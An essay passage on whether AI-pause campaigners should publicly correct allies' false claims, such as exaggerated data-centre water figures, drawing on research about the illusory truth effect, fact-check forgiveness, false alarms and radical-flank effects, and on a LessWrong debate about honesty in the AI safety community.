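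Repeating a statement can make people more likely to believe it, and the effect can last for weeks. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested people immediately and then a day, a week and a month later, and found the effect at every interval. Repeated statements received an average truth rating of 4.52, compared with 4.14 for new ones. More repetition also produces more belief. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people some statements as many as 27 times, and truth ratings kept rising.

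According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people who accept climate science find a sceptical claim more believable after seeing it repeated. An advocate who doubts the claim about the dry taps may therefore come to half-believe it after hearing it at every rally.

These findings apply only partly to a campaign, and they can't be used to calculate *g*. Most of the studies used trivia, according to *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, and few people have a stake in a topic like Malaysian jails. Repetition also does little to make extremely implausible statements more believable, according to earlier research that Ye and colleagues review. Above all, the experiments measure belief, and a resident may believe that the taps will run dry without going to a council meeting.

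They do suggest that campaigners usually overestimate *g*. Repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.46 standard deviations and in false ones by 0.33, a difference that was not statistically significant. So a campaign could expect repetition to add about as much belief to an accurate claim about peak water demand as to the claim about the taps. *g* is how much more the false claim achieves than the best true one on the same subject. If the false claim would win six points and the true one four, *g* is 2, and the break-even value of *p* falls to 0.2 even if exposure hurts no allies.

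The same research suggests how an ally could correct a claim. When people got some sign that a statement was false around the time they first saw it, on average they rated it as less true than a new statement when they saw it again. Telling people afterwards which statements were false worked especially well, and so did showing that the statements came from an unreliable source. Simple labels had no reliable effect. Some of these comparisons rest on very few results, so this ranking of methods is tentative.

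General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference either. This suggests that a remark like Fournes's in London, "We do not agree on everything", would do little to protect the crowd from a speaker's mistake. A host who names the mistake is more likely to protect them.

### How likely exposure is

Nobody seems to have measured how often journalists or opponents catch a campaign's false claims. The known cases are a biased sample, because they leave out the false claims that nobody has caught. They do show that people with few resources can expose a false claim. Masley found the thousandfold error in Hao's book in the year the book came out, and anyone who followed Food & Water Watch's sources could have found the mistake in its figure of 720 billion gallons. AI companies and their allies can also pay people to check a campaign's claims.

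Precise claims are the easiest to check. A campaigner who wanted to lower *p* could drop the figure and say only that AI is "draining our water", which an opponent would struggle to disprove because it could mean almost anything. She would be less likely to be exposed, but her audience would be no better informed, and an honest colleague would find it harder to correct her.

### What supporters forgive

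A campaign exposed for making a false claim may lose very little support among people who already back it. *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Reifler, Porter and Wood, 2020) reported that corrections of Donald Trump during the 2016 presidential campaign made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of his supporters, but didn't change how much they liked him.

Swire-Thompson, Ecker and colleagues (2020), in *They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar*, found this forgiveness among supporters of both major American parties. They showed people a mixture of true and false statements by a politician, then told them which were which. When there were as many true statements as false ones, people believed the false ones less but felt the same about the politician. When false statements greatly outnumbered true ones, people's feelings toward the politician cooled only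 very slightly.

*L* might be close to zero for a movement's committed members, who may feel about PauseAI much as partisans feel about their candidate. But a voter who abandons her party's candidate usually helps one she likes less, while a resident who loses faith in a pause campaign can just stop taking part. The campaign also needs to persuade people who don't support it yet, and they have no loyalty that would lead them to forgive it.

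The evidence on warnings is better. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths. The forecasters were honest, and the study can't show what each victim was thinking, but the most likely explanation is that people had stopped taking warnings seriously. A pause campaign depends on people believing its warning about extinction, so a few false alarms about other dangers could hurt it more than they would hurt a politician.

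The loss can also spread to people who did nothing wrong. In 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news to discredit vaccines in general. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimated that vaccination rates then fell by 23 to 39% in districts with more support for Islamist parties. Most of the health workers who lost parents' trust had no part in the ruse. A spy agency's deception about medicine is far graver than a bad statistic about AI's water use, so we can't expect an effect of the same size, but an opponent could likewise use a false claim about AI to discredit people who never made it.

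*Paranoia*, a LessWrong essay from November 2025, offers an explanation for such spillovers. It starts with the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Buyers can't easily tell a good car from a defective one, so when dishonest sellers arrive, buyers offer less for every car. Some owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers average quality and prices further. In the extreme case, only bad cars are left. Buyers can usually protect themselves by having someone inspect the car, unless the dishonest seller also owns the inspection business.

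The author had a similar experience early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The author relied on research by the CDC, the American public health agency, until, in the author's view, the agency lied about masks to save them for workers who needed them. After that, the author stopped listening to almost anything it said. Many good scientists surely still worked there, but there was no easy way to tell which ones to trust. This is one person's reaction, and others would describe the agency's advice on masks more charitably. But a senator's aide with twenty minutes to read about AI is in much the same position. If she learns that one group's water figure was false, she may ignore all the groups instead of finding out which of them check their figures.

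### Whether extreme allies help moderate ones

Some campaigners hope that an extreme ally will make them look reasonable. A PauseAI volunteer on LessWrong wrote of a "pincer movement" in which the most extreme campaigners (the radical flank) prepare an audience for moderates to persuade. The volunteer was going to speak candidly anyway, but found the idea reassuring in case candour turned out to be a mistake. If they are right, an ally's wild claims might do the cause some good even after someone exposes them.

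*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the idea in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately. In the animal-rights experiment, for example, the first group either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and doused meat lorries with blood.

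Radical tactics by the first group made people like the moderate group more. In the second experiment, which was about climate change, support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2 points out of 100. The moderates' tactics looked milder by comparison, so people identified more with the moderates. Radical demands did not increase support for the moderates. Radical tactics also reduced support for the radicals themselves. In the animal-rights experiment, their support fell by 0.95 points, about four times as much as the moderates gained on the same scale.

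In later experiments, the benefit depended on the circumstances. In *The Radical Flank* (2024), Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people fictional newspaper articles about two protest groups. A violent flank increased support for the moderates in a British study of 485 people. In an American study of 455, the contrast between the groups mainly reduced support for the radicals. The studies of real events that they review also had mixed results. Conservatives were more supportive of Black Lives Matter protesters' policy goals near protests that were partly violent and partly peaceful, but an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement. Green Party candidates won fewer votes where environmental sabotage had occurred nearby.

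Whether a radical flank helps moderates may depend on how the moderates respond to it. In an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, reported in *They're going too far*, a radical flank increased support for moderate climate activists when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, but not when they endorsed them.

None of these studies tested false claims, which are harder to recognize than radical tactics. Everyone can see that a protester has blocked a road, so a moderate immediately looks milder by comparison. A false claim makes its speaker look extreme only to people who know it is false. Until listeners learn that, the comparison hurts the honest speaker. People who have just heard that their taps will run dry may not be impressed by someone who expects slightly higher water bills. Once the claim is exposed, she might benefit from the contrast, but probably only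 if she has already said publicly that it was wrong. The Austrian result makes this plausible but does not establish it.

Simpson and colleagues add two cautions about their method. Participants read about both groups within minutes, which sharpens the contrast between them. In real life, impressions of the radicals might blur into impressions of the moderates over time. Also, nobody in the experiments tried to persuade participants that the two groups were really one, which opponents of a pause would certainly try to do.

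Pause campaigners already distance themselves from violence. Transformer reported that a man it linked to a 2026 attack had apparently posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. Some people hostile to AI celebrated the attack, but PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all forms of violence. PauseAI would find it harder to distance itself from a false statistic, because the people who repeat the statistic are often allies it wants to keep.

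### How honest the AI safety community is

Campaigners who correct their allies also have to ask how honest their own side is. In November 2025 someone on LessWrong wrote that they were proud to belong to the AI safety community as long as it kept high standards of integrity and honour, whatever was said about it by the super PACs (American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums). A commenter replied that the community didn't have particularly much of either, and asked people not to claim valour they lacked.

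Another commenter asked how the AI safety community compared with nine other groups, including AI companies, political parties, universities, religions and the US military. The critic's best guess was that outsiders were more likely to meet someone actively trying to deceive them in AI safety than in almost any of the other groups. The critic thought only AI companies and the US military warranted more caution.

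This seemed implausible to the person who had asked, since politicians are famous for lying. The critic answered that most politicians and religious leaders say false things without trying hard to make any particular person believe them. People in AI safety, the critic said, are unusually capable and determined, and many judge actions naively by their consequences, which makes it easier to justify a well-planned deception for a good cause. The critic's examples included Altman, Amodei and Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist donor whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud.

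One participant, who had been in the community for ten years, couldn't remember ever seeing people make extensive plans to manipulate others' beliefs. The participant worked for an organisation that explains AI to policymakers and others. The organisation worked hard to persuade people, and ran many test sessions with volunteers to see what confused them, but it was strict about saying only what its staff believed, including their uncertainties. The participant was happy to discuss experimental results that weakened the organisation's case, though not usually at the start of a short meeting.

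The critic said this was roughly the kind of planning they had in mind, and that most people leave out the part about honesty. The participant objected that FTX and Leverage, a research group the critic had also mentioned, were widely considered outliers, and that two bad cases couldn't show that deception was routine. The critic agreed that they hadn't established how representative the examples were.

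Given that concession, the harsh estimate is one person's impression. Part of the disagreement was about who belongs to the AI safety community. The critic thought about half of it worked for AI companies, and suspected the participant was not counting them. If they count, some of the evidence against the community is evidence against the companies that pause advocates want to stop. None of the examples involved a campaigner who repeated a false claim about water or jobs. When someone from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked how much caution the group deserved, the critic answered "very low", but rising as the group did more policy work.

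The critic's account of how deception can arise without liars is more useful than the ranking. A funder sets a standard in good faith, and applicants, also mostly in good faith, shape their work to meet it. The critic thought this happened when FTX was giving away large sums and people started projects on dubious premises to appeal to it. Protest groups could do the same if donors rewarded them for attendance. Miller's figures for the growth of PauseAI's protests included another group's supporters until a reader objected.

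Another commenter thought self-deception was the bigger problem. People notice that a claim helps their cause, question it less, and end up believing it. The critic agreed that this happens a lot but thought it was common everywhere, whereas deliberate planning was distinctive of AI safety. Self-deception is probably the more immediate danger for a campaigner deciding what to do about an ally's claim, because it requires no plan and would lead her to underestimate *p* and *L* without noticing.

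Some people want to make honesty a condition of membership. *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* calls for a powerful political bloc that would try to prevent dangerous AI while keeping high standards of integrity and reasoning. It also says that the obvious ways of building one would ruin what is good about rationalists' intellectual life.

The participant who defended the community also described a test for individuals. Almost every day, the participant hears an argument against AI and asks whether the same argument would have made shutting down social media seem imperative. This separates the strength of the argument from the listener's wish to see AI stopped. For example, social media companies' data centres consume water, but hardly anyone has called for closing Instagram to save water. Harm to teenagers is a closer case, because people have made that argument against social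 media for years. But Australia responded by barring under-16s from having accounts, not by closing the platforms. If there had been good reason to think a social network might escape its owners' control and kill everyone, most people would have wanted to shut it down.

The test is less useful to someone who already wanted to shut down social media, since nearly every argument will pass. It also measures only how much an argument would justify if it were true. If a data centre would leave a town without water within a year, that would be an excellent reason to stop it, even if it ran only a social network. The advocate at the rally still has to read the planning application to find out whether the claim is true. Her true complaint about electricity bills would not justify shutting down social media, but it is a good reason to make the developer pay for its own power lines.
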